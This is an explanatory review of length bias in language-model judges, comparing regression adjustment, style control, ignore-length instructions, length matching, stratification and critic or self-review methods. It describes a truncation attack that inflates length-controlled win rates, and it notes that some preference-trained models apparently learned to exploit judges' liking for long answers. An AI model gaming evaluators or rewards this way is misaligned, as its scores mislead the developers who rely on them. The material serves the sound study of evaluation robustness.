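# Prompt instructions, length matching and stratification as alternatives to regression for correcting length bias in language-model judges

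## What is length bias in a language-model judge, and how is a remedy tested?

A language-model judge is a large language model used to compare answers to a question or score them individually. Researchers and companies use these judges to compare and train chatbots because human raters are slow and expensive. Many judges favour the longer of two answers. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is the part of a judge's preference that depends on an answer's length rather than its quality.

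The best-known remedy, regression adjustment, fits a model of the judge's verdicts with length as one input, then predicts the verdicts the judge would give if the answers were equally long. Simpler remedies aim for the same result without a fitted model, such as telling the judge to ignore length or comparing only answers of similar length. Whether these simpler remedies work depends on what we mean by removing the effect of length and how we measure success.

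### How a judge produces a score

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up, pairwise judging. The judge receives a prompt with a question and two answers, and it names the better answer or declares a tie. Judges also tend to favour an answer because it was shown first or second, so a careful evaluator asks twice, with the order swapped, and counts a win only if both verdicts agree. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

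A benchmark can turn verdicts into a score for a whole model by comparing the model's answers with a fixed baseline answer to each question. AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, does this with 805 instructions. For each one, the judge gives the probability that the model's answer beats the baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. If the judge gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three questions, the win rate is 60%. A model compared with itself gets 50%.

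Leaderboards rank models by win rate, so length bias puts wordy models too high. A judge's verdicts can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, earns a reward for those the judge prefers, and becomes more likely to write similar ones. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes a judge built mainly to supply such rewards, which compares answers against written criteria, and tests it against reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. Length bias can do more harm in training than on a leaderboard. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warn that a judge's bias may grow and spread once its verdicts become feedback for other models.

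### Padding and wanted detail

Extra length can be padding, which adds nothing a reader would want, or it can carry information. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and the short answer is "Ten minutes, starting from boiling water."

A padded competing answer might read: "The right boiling time matters a great deal for a firm yolk. For a firm yolk, the time to aim for is ten minutes. So boil the egg for ten minutes, starting from boiling water."

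An informative competing answer might read: "Ten minutes, starting from boiling water. Add a minute if the egg is very large, and then move it straight into cold water, which stops the cooking and makes the shell much easier to remove."

The padded answer and the informative answer each have 35 words, while the short answer has six. A judge that prefers the padded answer to the short one is making a mistake, but one that prefers the informative answer may well be right, unless the reader wanted only the number. A method that uses only word counts cannot treat the two cases differently.

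Language-model judges distinguish added information from padding to some extent. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions in several styles and compared each style with its ordinary answers, using GPT-4 as the judge. Repeating the same answer three times or rambling about loosely related matters lowered the win rate below 50%. Detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers less often. Hu and colleagues therefore split quality into desirability, which covers properties such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer, which tends to grow with its length.

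Some judges prefer padding that looks like substance. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini always chose an answer with authoritative-sounding but empty clauses over a terse one with the same content, but marked down obvious filler. The judge seems to favor the appearance of substance, which word count measures only roughly.

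"Remove the effect of length" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that padding should earn nothing. It can also mean that answers should compete as if they were equally long, which takes away some of the credit for wanted detail too. The verdicts alone cannot settle how much of a judge's preference belongs under which heading. Xu and colleagues show this with a standard model of pairwise judging, in which the log-odds that the judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* are

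(θₐ − θ_b) + c(xₐ − x_b),

where θ is an answer's quality, x is its length or a similar surface feature, and c is the strength of the judge's liking for that feature. Take two answers that differ by one unit of length, and a judge that picks the longer one 73% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. A quality gap of 1 with c = 0 produces that figure, and so does a quality gap of 0 with c = 1. More comparisons do not help as long as every answer has its own unknown quality, because a shift in the qualities can always cancel a shift in c. Something else has to decide, such as human labels or an assumption about how length and quality go together.

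Correcting for length can make results worse when longer texts tend to be better, as they do in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. When Xu and colleagues corrected for length there, the share of the best summaries that their method found fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

### Where one can intervene

An evaluator can act on length at five points:

- **The answering model's prompt.** A brevity constraint tells the model to be concise or to stay under a word limit.
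- **The text of the answers.** Someone can cut every answer to a fixed length before judging, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests.
- **The choice of which answers meet.** In length matching, the tested answer faces a reference answer of about its own length. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval, on this idea.
- **The judge's prompt.** An ignore-length instruction tells the judge not to let length affect its verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave one to every judge they tested.
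- **The analysis of the verdicts.** Stratification splits the comparisons into groups by length difference and averages the results of the groups. Regression adjustment also belongs here.

A brevity constraint changes what the benchmark measures, since the model no longer answers as it normally would. Cutting an answer's text can remove the detail that made it good. Stratification leaves the answers and verdicts unchanged, but it corrects only a model's overall score, while training requires corrected verdicts on individual pairs.

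### How to tell whether a remedy works

Dubois and colleagues call a metric gameable if telling a model to be more or less wordy changes the model's score. They ran models with their normal prompt, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request for concision. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise, 50.0% with its normal prompt and 64.3% when asked for detail. They measure gameability as the normalised standard deviation of the win rate across the three prompts. For the plain win rate, it was about 25%. The ideal value may not be zero, because asking for detail can add information that readers want.

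Another test compares the whole leaderboard with a human one. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes yield a rating for each model. Spearman's rank correlation replaces the scores on both leaderboards with ranks and, for *n* models without ties, equals

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. This measure is not very sensitive to length bias. The plain AlpacaEval win rate already reached 0.94 across 38 models, even though a change of prompt could nearly triple one model's score. Regression adjustment raised the figure to 0.98, a gain for which Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07.

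Agreement with human verdicts on the same pairs is more direct, but people's own taste for length comes with it. In the comparisons that Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected in seven languages, people chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, so a program that only counted words would agree with them about that often. Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: it is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance would produce. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the human votes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and found that a raw agreement of 85% went with a kappa of only about 0.48. (Their raw figure also leaves out the pairs that people called a tie.)

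Another test uses only pairs whose correct answer is the shorter one. LLMBar, a test set for judges, contains groups of pairs in which the worse answer is meant to look attractive. In one group, Neighbor, the correct answer is longer in 13% of pairs. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the correct labels there 58% of the time, and 86% after a correction for length and format that they fitted with the help of such labels. However, always picking the shorter answer would score about 87%.

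A signed preference score measures length bias on pairs of answers with equal content but different lengths, where a fair judge should declare a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, computes it as the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer, and −1 means it always chose the shorter. The study's 50 pairs compare an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Equal content is hard to guarantee, and Gu and colleagues point out that expanding an answer may also change its fluency or style, which the judge may be reacting to. Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer, to check that judges still recognised a complete answer.

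Finally, researchers can attack the metric and measure how much the score rises. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline answer and about as long. A naive regression then attributes the losses to shortness. The manipulated answers had a plain win rate of 3.7%, which rose to 25.9% after regression adjustment without a safeguard and to 12.2% with one. Because the gain is measured relative to the plain win rate, that metric always scores zero on this test, even though anyone can raise it by asking a model for more detail. A good result shows resistance only to the attack tested.

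Three imaginary judges that never read the answers show which of these measures need company.

| Measure | Always picks the longer | Always picks the shorter | Flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameability | High | High | Near zero |
| Rank correlation with a human leaderboard | High if better models write more | High if better models write less | Near zero |
| Agreement with people (no ties) | Share of pairs where people chose the longer | Share of pairs where people chose the shorter | 50% |
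| Accuracy where the shorter answer is correct | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Signed preference at equal content | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Win rate gained by cutting bad answers short | None | Large | None |

A judge that flips a coin does well on gameability, signed preference and manipulation, so a remedy that improves those measures has achieved little if agreement with people falls.

Padding tests can miss a bias toward shorter answers. *BabelJudge* (2026) appends repeated sentences to an answer and counts a preference for the padded version as verbosity bias, so a judge that always picks the shorter answer never fails. Lukassen and colleagues pad the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others, which detects a bias against length as well as a bias toward it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) also detects both, by taking the judge's accuracy when the correct answer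 is longer and subtracting its accuracy when the correct answer is shorter. A judge that always picks the longer answer scores +100 points, and one that always picks the shorter answer scores −100.

Two-sided tests matter because current judges are not all biased in the same direction. Ten of the twelve judges in PRIMEAPE chose the longer answer more often than people did on the same pairs. On medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used a single prompt and warn against generalising. This is a little hard to reconcile with the other results, since even a judge that only matched people's preference for longer answers should show some correlation. Soumik's scores range from +0.44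 for Llama 3.3 to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to favour the shorter answer. A correction that assumes every judge favours longer answers can therefore make a judge's performance worse. When Xu and colleagues applied theirs to Claude Haiku 4.5, which also tended to favour shorter answers, the share of the best answers it found dropped from 0.93 to 0.87.

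## What does regression adjustment do, and what does it assume?

Regression adjustment estimates the direction and strength of the length effect from the judge's verdicts, so it does not assume in advance that the judge favours longer answers. AlpacaEval reports the adjusted figure, called the length-controlled win rate, by default alongside the plain win rate.

### The three terms of the model

A logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome by adding several terms together into a log-odds. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of 50%, and positive values mean more. In the model that Dubois and colleagues fit, the log-odds that the judge prefers tested model *m* to baseline model *b* on question *x* are

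(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ.

The model term, θₘ − θ_b, is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, and it is the same for every question.

In the length term, Δ is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the baseline answer, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Tanh squeezes the ratio Δ/s into the range from −1 to 1. A gap of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the baseline barely changes the length term. The coefficient φ is the strength of the length effect. Each tested model has its own φ, which is negative if shorter answers do better.

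The instruction term accounts for some questions being harder than others for the baseline model, which may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. γₓ is the difficulty of question *x*, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how strongly the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. The term makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two steps. They first estimate the 805 difficulties from all the models on the leaderboard together, with ψₘ − ψ_b fixed at one. They then keep those difficulties and fit θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores. With 128 models, they estimate 1,189 parameters from 103,040 verdicts.

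The regression gives each model one overall quality, adjusted only for the difficulty of the question. If every answer had its own unknown quality, we couldn't tell from the verdicts alone whether an answer won because it was better or because the judge prefers longer answers. When a model wins more often on the questions where its answer was longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

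### Setting the length term to zero

When two answers are equally long, Δ is zero and the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average over all questions of

100 · logistic((θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ),

where the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns a log-odds z back into a probability. The judge's individual verdicts stay as they were, as Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, points out. Only the average changes.

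Statisticians call this kind of estimate a controlled direct effect. Replacing the baseline model with the tested model can change the judge's verdict through the answer's length and through its other features. Length is a mediator, meaning a step on the causal path from the model to the verdict. The controlled direct effect is the change in the verdict from swapping the models while holding the mediator at a chosen value, here a length difference of zero. This effect includes the influence of everything except length, such as accuracy, tone, bullet points and any liking the judge has for answers that resemble its own, so the length-controlled win rate is not a pure measure of quality.

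The formula keeps two useful properties of a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and if model A scores 60% against model B, then B scores 40% against A. Dubois and colleagues also tried a simpler correction, the length-normalised win rate, which divides the plain win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference. This division does not preserve these properties. For example, dividing a plain win rate of 90% by 0.8 gives 112.5%.

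### Results on AlpacaEval

The table shows the win rates, in percent, that Dubois and colleagues obtained with the concise, normal and detailed prompts, before and after adjustment.

| Model | Concise, plain | Concise, adjusted | Normal, plain | Normal, adjusted | Detailed, plain | Detailed, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
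| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The adjustment works very well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose scores range over 41.4 points before it and 9.7 after it, and for Mixtral, whose adjusted scores lie within 0.7 points of each other. It does much less for the other models. The range for the older GPT-4 only falls from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grows from 5.4 to 6.2. Gameability looks better than these ranges suggest because it measures the spread relative to the size of the scores, and the adjustment raises the scores of most of these models. By that measure it falls from 26% to 10%. (AlpacaEval's documentation gives about 21% and 6%.)

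After adjustment, asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise answers still lowers its score by 8.1 points, while asking for detail raises it by only 1.6. Some of this remaining change may reflect real differences in quality, since the concise answers may omit content that deserved credit. The regression may instead underestimate the effect of length when answers are very short, and we can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

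On the leaderboard, the adjustment helps models that write short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline, and it gained 14.4 points and 20 places. Openly available models trained on preference judgements fell furthest in rank, which fits the suspicion that some of them had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers.

The length-normalised win rate came fairly close to the regression. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.96, against 0.98 for the regression and 0.94 for the plain win rate, and its gameability was 15%. The length-balanced win rate had almost the same figures, so most of the improvement in gameability does not require a regression. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on a 2024 benchmark with fairly simple English instructions and a single judging prompt.

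### The truncation attack

A developer can exploit the correction by truncating bad answers, as Dubois and colleagues did with GPT-4's answers. Nearly every short answer then loses, and nearly every answer of normal length wins.

In a naive regression, length explains these verdicts almost perfectly, so the fitted φ is very large. With the length difference set to zero, the regression then predicts that the cut answers would also have won at full length, although nothing in them justifies this.

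Regularisation reduces this problem by adding a penalty that grows with the size of φ. Because a large φ makes the fit worse, the regression attributes losses to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. The penalty lowered the win rate under attack from 25.9% to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain win rate of 3.7%, and had no noticeable effect on non-adversarial models. The length-normalised win rate was harder to exploit, rising by 3.6 points compared with 8.5 for the regularised regression.

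### When people also prefer longer answers

An invented example shows what the adjustment removes. Suppose a tested model and a baseline model are equally good, and the judge's log-odds are +0.6 when the tested answer is longer and −0.6 when it is shorter. The judge then prefers the tested answer with a probability of 64.57% in the first case and 35.43% in the second. If the tested model writes the longer answer on 80 of 100 questions, its plain win rate is

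0.8 × 64.57% + 0.2 × 35.43% = 58.7%.

The regression finds a model term of zero and a length effect of 0.6. It removes the length effect and reports 50%.

Now suppose that people like the extra length too, but only half as much, with log-odds of +0.3 and −0.3. Their probabilities are 57.44% and 42.56%, so the win rate among people is

0.8 × 57.44% + 0.2 × 42.56% = 54.5%.

In this example, the plain win rate overestimates how often people prefer the model's answers by about four points, and the adjusted win rate underestimates it by about four and a half. The regression worked as intended and removed the whole length effect, but people share half of that effect, which we can't learn from the judge's verdicts.

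In the human annotations that AlpacaEval's maintainers collected, people preferred the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths differed by more than 30 characters. The GPT-4 judge in the first version of the benchmark did so 68% of the time. A program that always picked the longest answer agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as an individual annotator did (65.7%). The maintainers suspect that their paid annotators focused too much on style. If so, the true preference for longer answers would be below 64%.

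Hu and colleagues found that adjusted win rates were 24 points higher than human win rates for concise answers, but 7 points lower for detailed answers and 17 points lower for answers written for higher quality.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

The regression assumes that length acts additively, so a given length difference shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every question. Each model has a single φ, which applies both to a request for the capital of France and to a request for an essay on the French Revolution, so it can only describe the average question. The formula also assumes that being longer helps exactly as much as being shorter by the same amount hurts. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

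Few studies test additivity directly. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a similar regression to 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots. They tested whether any two of five formatting features, such as bold text and lists, had an extra effect when combined, and found none among the ten pairs after correcting for multiple tests. They did not run this test for length. They also found that bold text mattered much less in conversations with several turns, but people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the number of turns may not be the cause. If the effect of bold text depends on the setting, the effect of length may too.

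The regression also assumes that, once the model and the question's difficulty are accounted for, longer answers are not better for some other reason. But a model may write more on subjects where its answers are better. Its longer answers will then win more often even if length has no effect on the judge, and the regression will wrongly remove that advantage as length bias. The instruction term helps only where a question's difficulty explains both the length and the result. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which is longer and may also be more likely to be correct. They want randomised trials to settle how much length itself contributes.

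A reliable fit needs many verdicts. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) puts the requirement at about 400 questions per comparison, so it reports plain win rates for the separate translation directions. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train chatbots and asked people to vote on the results. Their regression on 795 first-round votes gave a length coefficient of 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37. On 1,096 votes from a second round with newly trained models, the coefficient was 0.39, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. Because the first interval includes zero, the first round alone did not establish that longer answers had an advantage after the regression adjusted for formatting.

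More verdicts do not help if the lengths never overlap. If every answer from a model is at least two standard deviations longer than the baseline answer, the tanh stays between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then nearly constant, and the regression cannot separate it from the model term. The penalty on φ shifts the effect toward the model term, so a model that is always very wordy can keep most of the advantage from length that a model with more varied answer lengths would lose.

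Regression adjustment needs the data to include answers at the length for which it predicts, a condition epidemiologists call positivity. AlpacaEval does not check for this. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a case where the condition probably failed. One training method made a model's answers 1,883 characters longer on average, and the model's length-controlled win rate looked too high compared with its results on a benchmark with known correct answers. The paper suggests asking such a model for shorter answers to supply the missing data.

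Even with enough data, the result can depend on the method used to correct for length. Ayyagari had three judges compare newer models on AlpacaEval's questions and corrected the win rates in two ways, with a logistic regression and by keeping only questions where the tested answer was within 25% of the baseline answer's length. Qwen3-Next-80B stayed ahead of the larger Qwen3-235B under both methods and with every judge. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were 43% shorter than Qwen3-235B's, and its uncorrected win rate was lower with all three judges, but after correction the order depended on the judge and the method. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on the questions with similar answer lengths, but Flash was ahead under the regression, at 86.3% to 85.4%. These reversals occurred where the models were close or very different in length, which is where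 people most need a correction to give a clear answer.

Finally, the method assumes that one wants to compare models at equal length, which Dubois and colleagues list as a limitation. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better or merely wordier. But someone choosing a chatbot will receive its answers at their usual length, and may care more about how people would judge those.

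### How leaderboards control for length now

Chatbot Arena adopted a related method in 2024, called style control. Its ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which every chatbot has a strength and the log-odds that one beats another are the difference between their strengths. Li and colleagues added terms for answer length and for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. They measured the length difference as

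(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would give both pairs the same value because it divides every length difference by the same standard deviation.

Chatbot Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. With a shared coefficient, a model that is always wordy can be corrected using the effect of length on votes for other models. This helps when models' response lengths never overlap, but it assumes that length has the same effect for every model.

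The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. Other leaderboards use similar corrections, including the one described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Arena-Hard-v2, an automatic benchmark that uses a language-model judge, includes a length term in its Bradley–Terry model. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses this model to compare training methods.

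Most of these leaderboards rely on human votes, so their correction removes a preference that people actually expressed. The correction's effect on rankings varies. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models that complete programmers' code, a correction for length and response time barely changed the ranking's tiers. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' study, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, and the correction narrowed the gap between the two leading chatbots from 21 rating points to one.

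Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than formatting, but later results are less clear. Lists had a larger coefficient than length in Huang and colleagues' first round, and in the French votes bold text was more strongly associated with winning than length was. Longer answers usually contain more formatting, so the effects of length and formatting are hard to separate in a regression, and the coefficient for length depends partly on which other variables the model includes.

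The French study also casts doubt on whether a fuller correction gives a better ranking. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, and one fell by 48. Adding terms for length and language raised the share of votes the regression predicted correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%. Comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the corrected ranking measured ability better than the uncorrected one, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

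## Does telling the judge to ignore length work?

Telling the judge to ignore length is the easiest remedy to apply, since it adds one sentence to a prompt the evaluator has to write anyway. If it worked, it would also correct each verdict individually, which regression adjustment does not do. It had almost no effect in two direct tests, but both used school maths problems, and there are reasons to doubt that the result carries over to other kinds of answer.

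### The instruction in MT-Bench

The default prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 for pairwise judging contains the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." The judging criteria in the same prompt include depth and level of detail, which usually take more words. The judge therefore has to reward detail while ignoring the length that comes with it, and the prompt contains no instructions for separating the two.

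The repetitive-list test shows how a judge can mistake repetition for detail. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred the answer padded with repeated list items, while GPT-4 rarely did. In one pair, the question is about the central dogma of molecular biology, which describes how cells use genes to make proteins. The padded answer lists the two steps, transcription and translation, twice each. GPT-3.5 called it more detailed and Claude-v1 called it more in-depth, descriptions that closely match the prompt's criteria. GPT-4 noticed the repetition. All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so they were not choosing at random.

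Zheng and colleagues do not say which prompt they used for this test. It was probably the default one, which tells the judge to ignore length, in which case Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 failed despite the instruction. The researchers did not repeat the test without the instruction, so we cannot tell from the results what effect it had, or whether it contributed to GPT-4's good result.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" reports a roughly similar comparison for answer order, in which telling the judges to disregard order left most of the order effect in place. The test used 80 pairs of similar answers and counted how often a judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places. A shortened prompt left out the request for an explanation and instructions such as the one to avoid position bias. With it, the count fell from 52 to 50 for GPT-4, from 37 to 31 for GPT-3.5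 and from 19 to 18 for Claude-v1. Even with the full prompt, Claude-v1 favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of pairs.

Evaluators have given people the same instruction. The human raters for MT-Bench saw almost the same text as the judge. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare two chatbots, one trained on the 1,000 longest answers in a dataset and the other on all 52,000, and told them not to vote for an answer only because of its length. The first chatbot won 71.0% of 425 human preferences. Its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,810 characters, against 586 for the other. Zhao and colleagues take the vote as one piece of evidence that their chatbot was better and not merely wordier, but this holds only if the raters followed the instruction. We can't tell whether they did, because no second group rated the answers without it.

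Later work has the same gap. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff put the instruction in every judge's prompt, so their results do not show how the judges would have behaved without it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, which asks it to favour shorter answers rather than ignore length.

### A bare answer against a worked one

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, compared a judge's accuracy with and without the instruction to ignore length. They built 500 pairs of answers to school maths word problems from GSM8K, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. The wrong answer comes from a small model, Gemma-2B, and is about 139 tokens long, including its working.

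Every pair has two versions. In the first, the right answer shows its working and has about 103 tokens. In the second, it is only the final number, about two tokens. For a problem about how many children are following an ice cream truck, the right answer in the second version is just "25", and the wrong answer is several lines of faulty reasoning that arrive at 5. If a judge chooses correctly in the first version and wrongly in the second, removing the working has changed its verdict.

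Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose the right answer in 93.0% of pairs when both answers included working, and in 56.2% when the right answer was just a number. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 22.6%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Across eight judges, an average of 31.3% of verdicts changed from right to wrong.

Yang and colleagues then added an instruction to Llama 3.1 70B's prompt telling the judge to avoid bias, with length as the example: "the length of the outputs should NOT affect your judgment". Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 57.6%, or seven more correct verdicts out of 500.

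Adding a separate critic raised it to 94.0%. The critic is an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1,670 written analyses of judges' verdicts. Given the problem, the two answers and the verdict, it writes out its reasoning and then labels whether the verdict looks biased. If it does, the judge receives the analysis and produces a new verdict, and the cycle can repeat.

Most of the critic's benefit came from its reasoning. GPT-4o alone was right in 71.6% of pairs. Its accuracy rose to 76.4% when it was given only the critic's label (biased or unbiased), and to 91.2% when it was also given the critic's reasoning. Like an instruction to ignore length, the label alone alerts the judge to a possible bias without explaining what is wrong with the chosen answer.

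### The same pairs with newer judges

Newer models might follow such an instruction better. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the pairs with bare numbers to Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 26B. Their warning is more thorough than the earlier study's. It defines verbosity bias and tells the judge to focus on the final number, without penalising an answer for being short or favouring one for showing more work.

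They also tested a self-review, in which the judge criticises its own verdict. The judge first decides as usual. In a second call, it is prompted to reason step by step about whether that verdict shows verbosity bias. In a third, it receives this analysis and makes a final decision. This needs no other model, but it takes three calls instead of one.

The table shows accuracy in percent for both studies. The last column shows the approximate 95% margin of error for the change, in percentage points.

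| Judge | Treatment | Before | After | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Instruction | 56.2 | 57.6 | +1.4 | ±6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Trained critic | 56.2 | 94.0 | +37.8 | ±4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Warning | 94.0 | 95.2 | +1.2 | ±2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Self-review | 94.0 | 98.6 | +4.6 | ±2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Warning | 95.0 | 94.4 | −0.6 | ±2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Self-review | 95.0 | 95.8 | +0.8 | ±2.6 |
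| Gemma 4 26B | Warning | 76.4 | 75.4 | −1.0 | ±5.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Self-review | 76.4 | 91.6 | +15.2 | ±4.4 |

The margins come from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions,

1.96 · √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 500],

where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies before and after. None of the four changes from an instruction or warning exceeds its margin, and two of them are negative. The trained critic's gain is far outside its margin, as are the gains from self-review for Claude and Gemma. The gain for gpt-oss-120b is not.

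This formula assumes the two accuracies came from different sets of pairs, but each judge saw the same 500 pairs both times. The true margins are therefore probably narrower, depending on how many verdicts changed in each direction. Neither paper reports those counts for the warnings on these pairs. In the case most favourable to the warning, Claude changed only six verdicts, all from wrong to right, and chance alone would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. The warning would then have a real effect, but it would raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

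The two strongest judges also had little room to improve, because Claude made 30 errors and gpt-oss-120b made 25. The results for Llama and Gemma are more informative because those judges made 219 and 118 errors. The instruction lowered Llama's total by seven, and the warning raised Gemma's by five.

Yin and colleagues also ran the critic from the earlier study on their three judges. With it, Claude reached 97.8%, gpt-oss-120b 97.2% and Gemma 89.4%. Self-review did slightly better for Claude and Gemma and slightly worse for gpt-oss-120b, so the specialised critic seems to add little beyond self-review for judges of this strength. It also made little difference whether the prompt attributed the verdict to the judge itself or to another model. Claude reached 98.2% in the first case and 98.4% in the second.

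### Why a review may help where a warning does not

Warnings can reduce other biases. Yin and colleagues also tested authority bias, using questions about common misconceptions. They had a language model add invented citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers, and left the right answers plain. The warning raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, gpt-oss-120b's from 71.2% to 82.8% and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. All three gains are at least twice the margin of error. Self-review helped less, raising accuracy to 84.4%, 82.4% and 65.6%, respectively.

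The ranking of the two methods therefore reverses. The warning corrected 62 of the 106 authority pairs that Claude first got wrong, and the self-review corrected 28. Yin and colleagues found that the reviewing judge often recognised that a citation was invented and the claim was false, yet declared the verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

They suggest that strong models already contain knowledge of these biases but do not use it unless something brings it up. They think a fixed alert is not enough for biases that depend on an answer's content, and they count verbosity among these. Yang and colleagues similarly suspect that an instruction is too superficial to change a deep-rooted habit. Neither study tests these hypotheses directly.

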